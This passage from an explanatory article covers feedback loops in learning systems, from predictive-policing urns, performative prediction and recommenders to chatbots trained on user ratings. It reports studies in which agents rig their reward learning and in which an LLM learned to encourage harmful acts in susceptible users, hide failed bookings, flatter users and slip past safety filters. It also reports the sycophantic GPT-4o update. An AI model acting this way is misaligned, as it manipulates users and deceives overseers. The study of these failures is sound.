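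Residents' reports also help when the two areas in the model have equal crime rates, because giving the reports any weight at all eventually brings the patrols to an even split, whatever the starting data. Even a small amount of data that the system's decisions don't affect can therefore correct skewed patrols. But this relies on residents reporting crime at the true rate regardless of where the police go. Ensign and colleagues call this a strong assumption and suspect that it makes the simulated results look better than they should.

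### Counting an observation less where the system looks more

If patrols go to area A 90% of the time and area B the rest, they will find nine times as many incidents in A as in B, even if crime is equally common in both. Ensign and colleagues therefore propose discarding some of the discoveries. When an officer finds a crime, the program draws a second ball and adds the new record only if the two balls are different colours. An incident found in area A then has a 10% chance of being recorded, and one found in area B has a 90% chance.

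The table works through 1,000 days of this 90/10 split, with a true rate of 10% in both areas and no luck either way.

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 900 | 100 |
| Incidents found | 90 | 10 |
| Incidents kept after the second draw | 9 | 9 |
| Incidents weighted by inverse probability | 100 | 100 |

The kept records show equal crime, so the urn drifts back towards an even split. If the true rates were 10% and 11%, the program would add balls in the ratio 10 to 11, and the urn would settle at the correct 52% for area B.

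The last row uses a standard method from survey statistics, which Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952. Instead of throwing records away, the analyst divides each one by the probability of observing it:

$$\hat{T} = \sum_{i \text{ observed}} \frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is what was found on occasion $i$ and $p_i$ is the probability that someone was there to look. An event with a 10% chance of being seen counts ten times when someone sees it, which on average makes up for the nine times in ten when nobody does. Ensign and colleagues point out that their second draw makes the same correction by rejecting records.

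Weighting keeps all the data, but its estimates can be noisy. In the example, the estimated crime rate over 1,000 days has a standard error of 1 percentage point in area A and about 3 points in area B. If patrols went to area B only 1% of the time, the standard error there would be 10 points, as large as the rate. If they never went there, no weight could recover the missing incidents. Both versions of the correction therefore need a system that sometimes collects data from every area and records how likely it was to do so. A chatbot developer comparing two styles of answer has the same problem if very few users have seen one of them.

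In the Oakland simulations, the corrected urn approached the true shares. Ensign and colleagues also ran an implementation of PredPol's prediction method, retraining it each day on the previous 180 days of incidents. Across 300 simulated years, the uncorrected allocations varied widely from run to run, while the corrected ones fluctuated around the true shares. The correction filters only the incoming data, so a police force could use it without access to the vendor's code.

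The correction fixes uneven sampling but not inaccurate records. Suppose officers record twice as many incidents per visit in area A for the same behaviour, perhaps because they stop more people there. In the 90/10 example, they would then record 180 incidents in area A and 10 in area B. The second draw would leave 18 and 9, and area A's share of patrols would settle at two-thirds. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that crime data are skewed by area and type of crime, and that their remedy might fail if the records don't reflect the true rates.

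All of this evidence comes from simulations of drug crime, whereas PredPol was mainly used to predict property crime. Victims often report burglaries and car thefts themselves, so the loop may well have been weaker in practice. PredPol is no longer sold under that name. The Los Angeles police, one of its oldest customers, stopped using it in April 2020, having been unable to measure its effect on crime, and Santa Cruz, the company's home city, banned predictive policing that year. Around 38 cities were using the software in 2021, according to the digital-rights group EFF. In August 2023 the police-technology company SoundThinking announced that it was taking over the engineers, patents and customers of PredPol's maker, by then called Geolitica, which was to close at the end of the year. Predictive policing continues. SoundThinking sells ResourceRouter, which it describes as software that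 directs patrols, and Atlas of Surveillance's *Worcester Police Department* lists the Worcester police as a user.

### The hot stove effect

A simpler way to avoid the runaway growth in the urn is to divide the number of incidents by the number of visits. Ninety incidents in 900 visits and ten in 100 both give a rate of 10%. But averages can be misleading too, if a low one causes the system to stop collecting data.

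Suppose a developer tests a new style of answer that 60% of users would like, to replace one that 50% like. The developer drops the new style if fewer than half of its first five ratings are positive, which happens 32% of the time. After that, nobody sees the new style, so no further ratings can correct the mistake. A bad style that only 40% of users like has the same 32% chance of passing the test. If it passes, though, users keep rating it, its average falls towards 40%, and the developer learns that it is worse than the old style.

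Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. They showed that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are. The bias is strongest for risky options, because their results vary more and so produce more bad first impressions, and for novel options, because learners have little earlier experience to weigh against a bad result.

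The effect doesn't require the learner to abandon an option completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which the learner takes two readings of an option whose true average is zero and whose standard deviation is 1. If their average is positive, the learner takes ten more readings, and otherwise only one more. The average of all the readings has an expected value of −0.141, and it is negative for 58.7% of learners. After a first average of +1, ten more readings bring the expected overall average down to 0.17, but after a first average of −1, one more reading brings it up only to −0.67. Every reading is accurate, and a plain average would be unbiased if the number of readings were fixed in advance.

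More sophisticated learning helps only partly. Denrell proves that Bayesian learners, who properly account for the amount of evidence, are right on average, but under standard assumptions more than half of them end up with estimates that are too low. The 2017 paper *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* found a downward bias in common bandit algorithms, which are closer to deployed software than Denrell's learners are. Online reviews can go wrong in the same way. Denrell notes that if people avoid products with poor reviews and review only what they buy, undeserved bad reviews last longer than undeserved good ones.

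The bias fades if the learner keeps sampling every option, but this means it also keeps choosing options that really are worse. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning makes people and organisations more willing to try risky and new things, but also more likely to persist with bad options. A developer faces the same trade-off. Showing the apparently worse style to a random 5% of users would eventually reveal whether it had been misjudged, and the known probability would allow the developer to use inverse-probability weighting. But if the style really is worse, those users get worse answers for as long as the sampling continues.

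### Predictions that change the outcome

In the urn model, the officer's choice affects which crimes enter the record but not how many crimes there are. A system's decisions can also change the outcomes. A bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict, and examines what happens if the developer keeps retraining the model on the results.

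Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that arises while that model is in use, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the model's loss, or error, on a data point $z$. Each round of retraining picks the model that would have done best on the data produced under the previous one:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

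If retraining returns the same model, that model is performatively stable. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model whenever

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model. The number $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If people react weakly enough to the model, this factor is below 1 and the model converges to the stable one.

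Suppose 5% of the bank's borrowers would default at its lowest interest rate, which it charges when it predicts no risk. Each percentage point of predicted risk raises the interest rate enough to add half a percentage point to the default rate. If the bank predicts 5%, it observes 7.5%. It retrains, predicts 7.5% and observes 8.75%, and over further rounds both figures approach 10%. With squared error as the loss, $\gamma/\beta$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, so the condition holds and the gap to 10% halves each round.

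At 10% the predictions match the outcomes, so retraining doesn't change them. But half of these defaults happen only because of the prediction. If the bank had predicted 0% and charged everyone the lowest rate, 5% would have defaulted. That model would also have been better by the bank's own measure, with an average squared error of 0.05 instead of 0.09. The bank can't learn this from the data it collects at the stable point, because none of its borrowers got the lowest rate.

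This is why a stable model need not be a good one. It is the best model for the data it produces, but another model might produce better data. Perdomo and colleagues show that any stable model is within $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ of any model with the lowest possible loss, where $L_z$ measures how strongly the loss depends on the data, so the two are close when people react weakly. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that $L_z$ can be so large that this limit guarantees nothing. They construct a problem in which retraining converges to the available model with the highest loss. This happens whenever $\varepsilon$ lies between $\gamma/2\beta$ and $\gamma/\beta$, a range that satisfies the condition for convergence.

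Aiming for the lowest loss instead isn't obviously better for the people being scored. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a biased coin that can be read as two groups of people. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of the other would succeed if the model gave everyone the same score, and a quarter of any gap between the groups' scores is added to the gap between their success rates. The stable model predicts 63% and 37%, which match the actual rates. The model with the lowest loss predicts 70% and 30%, which pushes the actual rates to 65% and 35%. Its loss is lower because it drives the groups further apart, and outcomes closer to certainty are easier to predict.

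When the conditions fail, retraining may never settle. Suppose an outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 otherwise. Every retrained model is then wrong, and the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Such sudden jumps occur in practice because institutions often act on a prediction only when it crosses a threshold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites data from Wisconsin's public schools, where pupils whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a cutoff could receive extra help. The actual graduation rate was much higher just below the cutoff than above it. Someone who naively retrained the model on those results might conclude that the pupils receiving help were never at risk, and take the help away.

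Beyond the threshold, a single stable model can also be very hard to compute. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) places the problem, just past that point, among those with no known efficient general method. Farina and Perdomo get around the difficulty by letting the developer choose at random among the successive models produced by any "no-regret" algorithm, meaning one whose average loss over time approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. An even mixture of these models becomes stable however people react. In the alternating example, a suitable mixture contains models just above and just below one half. The result explains why many ordinary training methods don't get out of control, but the mixture is stable only in the same sense as before, so it can still be much worse than a model that nobody has tried.

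None of these theorems applies directly to a large language model. The original convergence result requires a loss with a single, well-curved minimum, which large neural networks don't have. Even the newer result needs a no-regret algorithm, which is generally not available for such networks. The bank example still shows a risk in evaluating these models, which can fit their latest feedback perfectly because they helped to produce it.

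### Popularity in recommender systems

Recommender systems combine these problems. People mostly click on what they are shown, and the system uses those clicks to decide what to show next. If a music service recommended two equally good songs in proportion to their past plays, it would behave like the urn with equal crime rates, and one song might end up with 90% of the plays through early luck. The play counts alone would not show whether that song was better. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of correction methods, identifies separating quality from popularity created by the system as a central difficulty.

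*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) simulated the loop with about a million film ratings from 6,040 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. In each of 20 rounds, a program recommended films to every user, simulated which ones the user picked, added these to the user's profile and retrained. The researchers tried three algorithms. One looked for users with similar ratings, one learned a compact numerical description of each user and film, and the simplest recommended the most popular films the user had not yet seen.

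With all three algorithms, the average popularity of the recommended films rose over the rounds. The share of the catalogue recommended to anyone fell, most clearly for the algorithm with the compact descriptions, which had started with relatively varied recommendations. Users' profiles also moved away from their original mix of genres, and men's and women's profiles became more alike. Women made up 28% of the users and had given a quarter of the ratings. Their profiles moved further from their original preferences than men's did, towards a population average dominated by men's ratings.

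Mansoury and colleagues stress that the users' profiles changed, not necessarily their tastes. That is still a problem for the recommender, which learns only from the profiles. But the simulation makes some drift almost inevitable, because its users picked films by their position in the list, regardless of genre, and never found one through a friend or a search. In a real service, films found in those ways would play the same part as residents' crime reports in the urn model, and would probably slow the drift.

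Evidence from real services is scarcer. The 2025 review included only studies that tested a method on live users or in a simulation, a requirement that alone excluded about 90% of candidates. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) reports a live experiment comparing personalised recommendations on a news site with the existing system, which gave considerable weight to an article's overall popularity. Personalisation reduced popularity bias on all three measures. For example, the percentage of popular items fell by just over 4% in relative terms.

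The news experiment's result is consistent with the simulation, because Mansoury and colleagues compared each algorithm with its own earlier rounds, whereas the news experiment compared two systems over a fairly short period. A personalised system can start out less biased than one built around popularity and still become more biased with each retraining, and only a much longer live test could detect that. In the news experiment, popularity bias was highest among the least active readers. A recommender has little data on people who rarely visit, so it may keep showing them articles that are already popular, and their few clicks then make those articles more popular.

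## Can a learning system influence the people who rate it?

In the loops described so far, a system's decisions affected which events were recorded or, as with the bank's interest rates, how those events turned out. A system that learns from ratings can also change the people who give them. If a chatbot's answer persuades users that a bad plan is a good one, they may click thumbs-up, and training then makes such answers more common. People may also pick up a system's errors just by seeing its output often, even if its training doesn't reward this.

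### Steering what is learned

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn their goal while acting on it. An agent is a program that chooses actions to maximise its reward, and a reward function is the rule that scores the results. An agent that learns this rule from people can raise its score by performing better or by steering the learning process towards a rule that is easier to satisfy.

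Their running example is a child choosing between banking and medicine, who asks one parent and accepts the answer as final. The banking reward function gives 10 and the medical one gives 1, because the example assumes that banking is the easier goal. Suppose the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who maximises reward will ask the mother, and so picks a reward function without learning anything.

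Armstrong and colleagues then add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother. The child still asks her, because that brings 9 and asking the father would bring only 1. But asking the father is better under either reward function, since it would score 10 instead of 9 by the banking rule and 1 instead of 0 by the medical rule. The child gives up a guaranteed point to be judged by the easier rule.

To say when this can happen, let $h$ be a complete record of the agent's actions and observations. A learning process $\rho$ gives each reward function $R$ a probability $P(R \mid h, \rho)$ after that record. The agent doesn't know which environment $\mu$ it is in, but it starts with prior probabilities $\xi$. The process is uninfluenceable if there is some rule $\eta$, linking environments to reward functions, such that for every $R$ and $h$

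$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

In words, the right reward function depends only on facts about the world. The agent's actions can reveal those facts but can't change them.

A weaker property, unriggability, concerns averages. Write $e_\rho(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R$ for the average reward function after record $h$. The process is unriggable if, starting from any partial record $h_m$, the sum

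$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. No way of acting then shifts the average of what the agent expects to learn. Whether the child's question has these properties depends on what the child believes about the parents.

| The child's belief | Asking the mother gives | Asking the father gives | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | banker half the time | banker half the time | uninfluenceable |
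| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | banker half the time | banker half the time | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | banker | doctor | riggable |

If the parents' answers are independent, the child has no reason in advance to ask one rather than the other. But if the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask decides the career, so the answer isn't simply a fact about the world.

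Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward functions if the set of possible environments is large enough. An agent that maximises expected reward behaves identically under both. This equivalence offers limited reassurance, because the agent may learn goals that nobody intended from the uninfluenceable process.

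In their chess example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it earns the reward if its opponent wins. White and black victories remain equally likely to be the goal, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the rule anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

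An agent can also gain by avoiding feedback. In a small grid simulation, an agent could walk to either parent, to a pile of money or to a stethoscope. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided them and took the money. Because it hadn't asked them, its reward function remained an even mixture of the rewards for the two careers, which gave taking the money a value of 4.9. By the parents' standard, that trip had a value of −0.1, and walking straight to the stethoscope would have had a value of 0.9.

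Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to define the goal as the reward function that people would have chosen if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still persuade people afterwards, but that doesn't change what they would have chosen without it. For a chatbot, the nearest practical equivalent may be ratings from people who have never used it. Live feedback lacks this protection, and Armstrong and colleagues think that any learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

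The theory assumes that agents know how their own learning works and plan around it. Training on ratings can have a similar result even if the system doesn't plan, because it also reinforces answers that changed the rater's mind and earned high ratings as a result.

### Which preferences should count?

An uninfluenceable process needs a fixed fact about what people want, but people's preferences change, sometimes because of the system itself. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which preferences a system should serve when this happens. In their main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob at first rates this at −100, but the exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates further exposure at +100. If the system will make at least three recommendations, it therefore gets the highest total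 of Bob's ratings, each counted as he gives it, by converting him. Bob's original preferences favour never showing him such material and his new ones favour always showing it, so no policy is best under both.

Bob's later preferences may be genuine even though the system produced them. The mathematics would be the same if the system had introduced him to something he disliked at first and later came to value, such as piano practice. Carroll and colleagues point out that the formal structure may not be enough to identify the right answer, so someone has to make a moral judgment about which influence is acceptable.

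"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives and finds a flaw in each. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time roughly count Bob's rating at each moment, which favours turning him into a conspiracy theorist. Chatbot training based on people's verdicts on finished answers is closer to counting only his final opinion, which ignores his earlier preferences. If the system counts only his initial preferences and Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him one, even if he later has doubts. The most cautious objective allows only policies that every version of Bob would prefer to having no system, and in this example the only such policy is to do nothing.

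Shortening the system's planning horizon doesn't solve the problem in general either. A system that optimizes only its next recommendation wouldn't start converting Bob, because the first exposure scores badly. But it would still choose clickbait, which gets a click now and reduces the user's trust later.

### Chatbots trained on simulated users

These arguments show that ratings can reward manipulation, but not that ordinary training would produce it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each response from 1 to 10. After each round of conversations, the researchers updated the model, using the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth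 as thumbs-down examples, then collected conversations with the new version. They repeated this until ratings stopped rising. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, can learn directly from thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, without paired comparisons.

They wrote four kinds of task, with 28 variants and 128,000 starting prompts in all.

| Task | Variants | Starting prompts | Situation | What the model learned to do |
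|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | 12 | 76,800 | The user feels drawn to something harmful, such as gambling or theft | Encourage it |
| Booking assistance | 4 | 12,800 | The booking tool fails, which the user can't see | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on actions | 8 | 25,600 | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
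| Political questions | 4 | 12,800 | The question reveals the user's views | Agree, however extreme the views |

Before this training, the model had given almost no harmful answers outside the advice task, although its political answers were already fairly sycophantic. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a gambling problem wondered about taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and gave tips for not getting caught. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

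In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. That is plausible for the booking task, where no user can see the failed tool, but not for therapy, where many people would value honest advice. The researchers therefore reran the therapy task with a mixed population. Each prompt included a short profile of the user, similar to the memory feature in commercial chatbots. The profiles described some users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and these susceptible users rated it highly when it encouraged them. The other users were described as independent, and they rewarded sound advice.

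Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate answers. This fits the sycophancy theorems, which apply to each prompt separately, so high scores on a few users' prompts can change the model's behaviour on those prompts alone. Such targeting also makes the problem hard to find. Even if every answer to a susceptible user were harmful, a random sample of 100 conversations would have a 13% chance of containing no harmful answers.

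In another run, half the users were susceptible, and the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, red or blue, with no mention of gullibility. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before, possibly because describing someone as gullible had made it more careful. When the starting prompts gave no clue about who was susceptible, the model had to judge from users' replies, and did so imperfectly. About 75% of its conversations with susceptible users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users.

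Standard tests missed most of this. Training on user ratings often left scores on public sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks unchanged, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. Asking the model to write out its reasoning before answering didn't help much, because it almost always used that reasoning to present the harmful advice as good for the user.

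### Attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues first tried adding data from two public safety datasets. Harmful behaviour in the therapy task fell only a little, even when this data made up as much as 75% of the training examples. But the model's benchmark scores improved, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the safety data had worked.

In the second approach, another model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and removed harmful ones from the training data. The researchers tried a general instruction, a longer set of principles, a five-point harm scale with a strict cutoff, and a version that turned rejected conversations into thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four was clearly best.

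In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to raise doubts about whether the user should book, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. Users would soon discover that a booking didn't exist, but they might never suspect that the weather advice was hiding a tool error. The judge often missed the deception too, although the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

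Filtering failed differently in the therapy and political tasks. The judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the remaining borderline examples were enough for the model to learn much more harmful behaviour. This resembles the imperfect sycophancy detector in the earlier worked example, except that here the model also generalised from what the filter let through to behaviour it would have caught.

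### Are simulated users realistic enough?

All of these users were simulated by language models, and the researchers' instructions made some of them reward harmful answers. In three of the tasks, the model being trained and the model rating it started as the same Llama model, so some of the learned behaviour might exploit quirks that people don't share. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. The booking tool always fails, and in the advice task users who take the harmful action have a good experience and give higher ratings afterwards.

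They reply that they wanted to show what can emerge, not how often it does, and that the 2% result greatly reduces how much realism they need, since it is enough for a small minority of real users to sometimes reward harmful answers. They also argue that repeatedly deploying such models to real people would be costly and possibly unethical. They point to a study with human evaluators by Wen and colleagues from the same year, which found that training on human feedback can make models better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers are right. Evaluators should be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the particular evaluator who will judge it.

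The reply makes a fairly convincing case that this behavior is possible. The researchers built in the reward for harmful answers, but not the model's ability to find those answers by random sampling after safety training, or to identify the users who would reward them. The experiment is much weaker evidence of how likely the behavior is in a commercial product, which would probably use a more capable model and feedback from many more sources. It also dates from 2024, and its results may not apply to current models.

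Later evidence from real users supports the assumption about ratings. Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could lead users to adopt false beliefs, or to hand over moral judgments or important personal decisions. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user, roughly a sixth of the 2% in the experiment, though vulnerability doesn't necessarily make someone reward bad advice. In the separate set of rated conversations described earlier, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received more thumbs-up than average.

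A developer can't rely on a reward model to remove this tendency. Sharma and colleagues used artificial prompts to test a model trained to score helpful, honest and harmless answers highly, and it sometimes gave a higher score to the response that was riskier for the user. Conversations with moderate or severe risk also became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear because the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed.

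None of this shows that training on ratings taught Claude to manipulate anyone. In the conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, most users sought confirmation and built on it when they got it, and the risk usually grew as the conversation continued. Users and Claude influenced each other, and users who adopt a false belief in this way tend to rate the conversation highly.

According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic answers made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts with others. The study also found that these answers increased people's trust in the AI and dependence on it. If trust leads to higher ratings, the feedback will favour the answers that had these effects.

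### How people pick up a system's bias

A system can also change people's judgment without being trained to win their approval. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants in all. In the first, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the groups were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgments, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new groups.

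The network amplified the bias because the judgments were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with a 3-point bias towards "sad", its bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it classified every group as sad. If the faces don't help to predict the label, the best guess is always the more common label, so a 53% majority becomes 100%. Random errors can therefore magnify a small bias when a system has to pick one answer, even though they average out when it estimates a proportion.

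Another 50 people then worked with the biased network. On each of 300 trials, they gave their own judgment, saw the network's answer, and could change their mind. When the network's answer differed from theirs, they switched about a third of the time. More importantly, their first judgments, made before they saw the network's answer, also shifted. They called 49.9% of groups sad before working with the network, 50.7% in the first block of trials with it, and 61.4% in the last.

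Replacing the network with people removed the effect. Participants who had studied the first group's judgments chose "more sad" about 55% of the time, hardly more than the first group. People who then saw those participants' answers chose "more sad" 51.5% of the time, not significantly different from 50.6% before. The researchers also switched the labels to separate the effect of the answers from the effect of believing they came from an AI. When they presented the network as a person, people's "more sad" judgments rose from 50.5% to 55.3%. When they presented human answers as coming from an AI, the judgments rose from 49.0% to 54.6%. Both the AI's stronger bias and people's beliefs about AI contributed to the effect.

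Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, although they didn't retrain the network on the judgments of people it had influenced. If a developer did, the bias could grow faster than it would with unchanging raters. In the earlier worked example, agreement with mistaken users reached 76% after five rounds. If contact with the chatbot also raised the raters' 60% preference for agreement by two percentage points after each round, agreement with mistaken users would reach 88%. The two-point increase is an assumption, since the face experiment doesn't show how fast such a preference would change.

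The second experiment separated harmful influence from helpful influence. On each trial, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went from left to right, and later saw an algorithm's estimate. One algorithm was always correct, and another overestimated by about 25 percentage points on average. After 30 trials with the biased algorithm, people's estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, up from 0.6 at the start, an increase of about a twelfth of the algorithm's bias. With the accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but Glickman and Sharot measured equally strong effects. People who underestimate a system's influence on them are unlikely to correct for it when they rate its answers.

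The third experiment used pictures from Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When asked for financial managers, it produced white men 85% of the time. Participants chose which of six people, one man and one woman from each of three racial groups, was most likely to be a financial manager. After seeing the generated pictures, they chose the white man 38% of the time, up from 32%. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change.

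### Replication and persistence

Glickman and Sharot repeated the dot and picture experiments with new participants and got similar results. Independent support so far seems to come from related experiments rather than exact replications. One of these related experiments examines whether people keep a bias after the AI is gone.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, had 175 students classify fictional tissue samples by which of two colours was more common. A simulated AI gave correct advice on every type of sample except one, which it always got wrong. Students told nothing about its accuracy misclassified 29% of those samples while using it. After the experimenters switched it off, these students still misclassified 19% of them, compared with 3% of equally difficult samples on which its advice had been right. They also estimated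 its overall error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, so recognising that the AI made mistakes hadn't fully protected them from its influence.

Telling students beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong lowered the two figures to 13% and 7%, but after the AI was gone, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. In a second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias reduced the bias people acquired. In a third, people who had seen the warning still made more errors with the AI than people who worked without the AI. The unassisted test came straight after the assisted one, so these experiments don't show whether the bias would last for days or weeks.

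Influence can also reduce an existing bias. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025), 782 people across four experiments chose personality traits to describe strangers from their photographs. When supposed AI recommendations matched gender stereotypes, participants' choices became more stereotyped than those they made alone. Recommendations that contradicted the stereotypes were less persuasive, but they removed and even reversed the original bias, and explanations written by GPT-3.5 made these recommendations more effective. However, participants could see the advice while choosing, so Allan and colleagues measured how far people followed it, whereas Glickman and Sharot's participants judged the faces and dots before the AI's answer appeared.

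## What has gone wrong in products that learn from their users?

These experiments used faces, dots and simulated users as stand-ins for products with millions of users. There is less evidence from the products themselves. Outsiders can't see which signals a company trained on, and companies seldom explain publicly what went wrong, so most of the detail comes from the people who built the systems.

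### Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, and advertised that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Within hours Tay was posting racist and politically charged messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times by then, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised on 25 March. He wrote that the company had built filters into Tay and tested it with users before launch, but had overlooked this kind of attack. The offensive tweets were public, so nobody needed a monitoring system to notice them. Microsoft dealt with the problem by withdrawing Tay.

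Microsoft's statements about Tay support only part of the common claim that the chatbot learned racism from abusive users. The BBC's *Tay* took Microsoft's apology to mean that Tay's views were a result of "nurture, not nature". Microsoft said that a group of users coordinated an attack and "exploited a vulnerability", and a spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* accused them of abusing "Tay's commenting skills". Neither phrase shows that the conversations changed the model, because a chatbot can produce racist tweets without learning anything if it repeats what someone has just typed.

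eWeek also describes Tay as parroting users at first and later generating such conversations of its own. That is what one would expect if Tay had learned from them, but a fixed model that picks up the tone of the messages in front of it would do the same. Tay is therefore good evidence that hostile users can get offensive output from a public chatbot within a day, and rather weak evidence about incremental learning.

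### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is much better documented. OpenAI published two explanations within about a week of the release. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and published an outside account, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

The update combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

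A small calculation shows how this could happen. If the total reward is a weighted sum of several signals, the reward gap for flattery is the same weighted sum of the separate gaps:

$$\Delta = \sum_k w_k\, \Delta_k$$

Suppose flattering answers score 0.3 points lower than candid ones on the primary signal and 0.4 points higher on the thumbs signal. With weights of 70% and 30%, flattering answers score 0.09 points lower overall, so training slightly discourages flattery. With equal weights, they score 0.05 points higher, so training encourages it, although no user's taste has changed. Testing changes separately can miss such a reversal. If two changes each raise the relative score of flattering answers by 0.06 points from the original −0.09, either one alone leaves it negative, but both together make it positive.

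OpenAI has not published its weights, so nobody outside can check whether the real numbers looked like this. Its account also does not report an experiment that removed one change at a time from the finished update. The other explanations are similar. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter first statement, attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams investigating it found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. It is less clear how new the thumbs signal was. In a blog post (2025), the programmer Simon Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the clicks this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. But the first statement describes them as an ordinary part of how the company teaches its models.

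The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. When one user mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, it replied that the idea "has potential".

### What the checks showed

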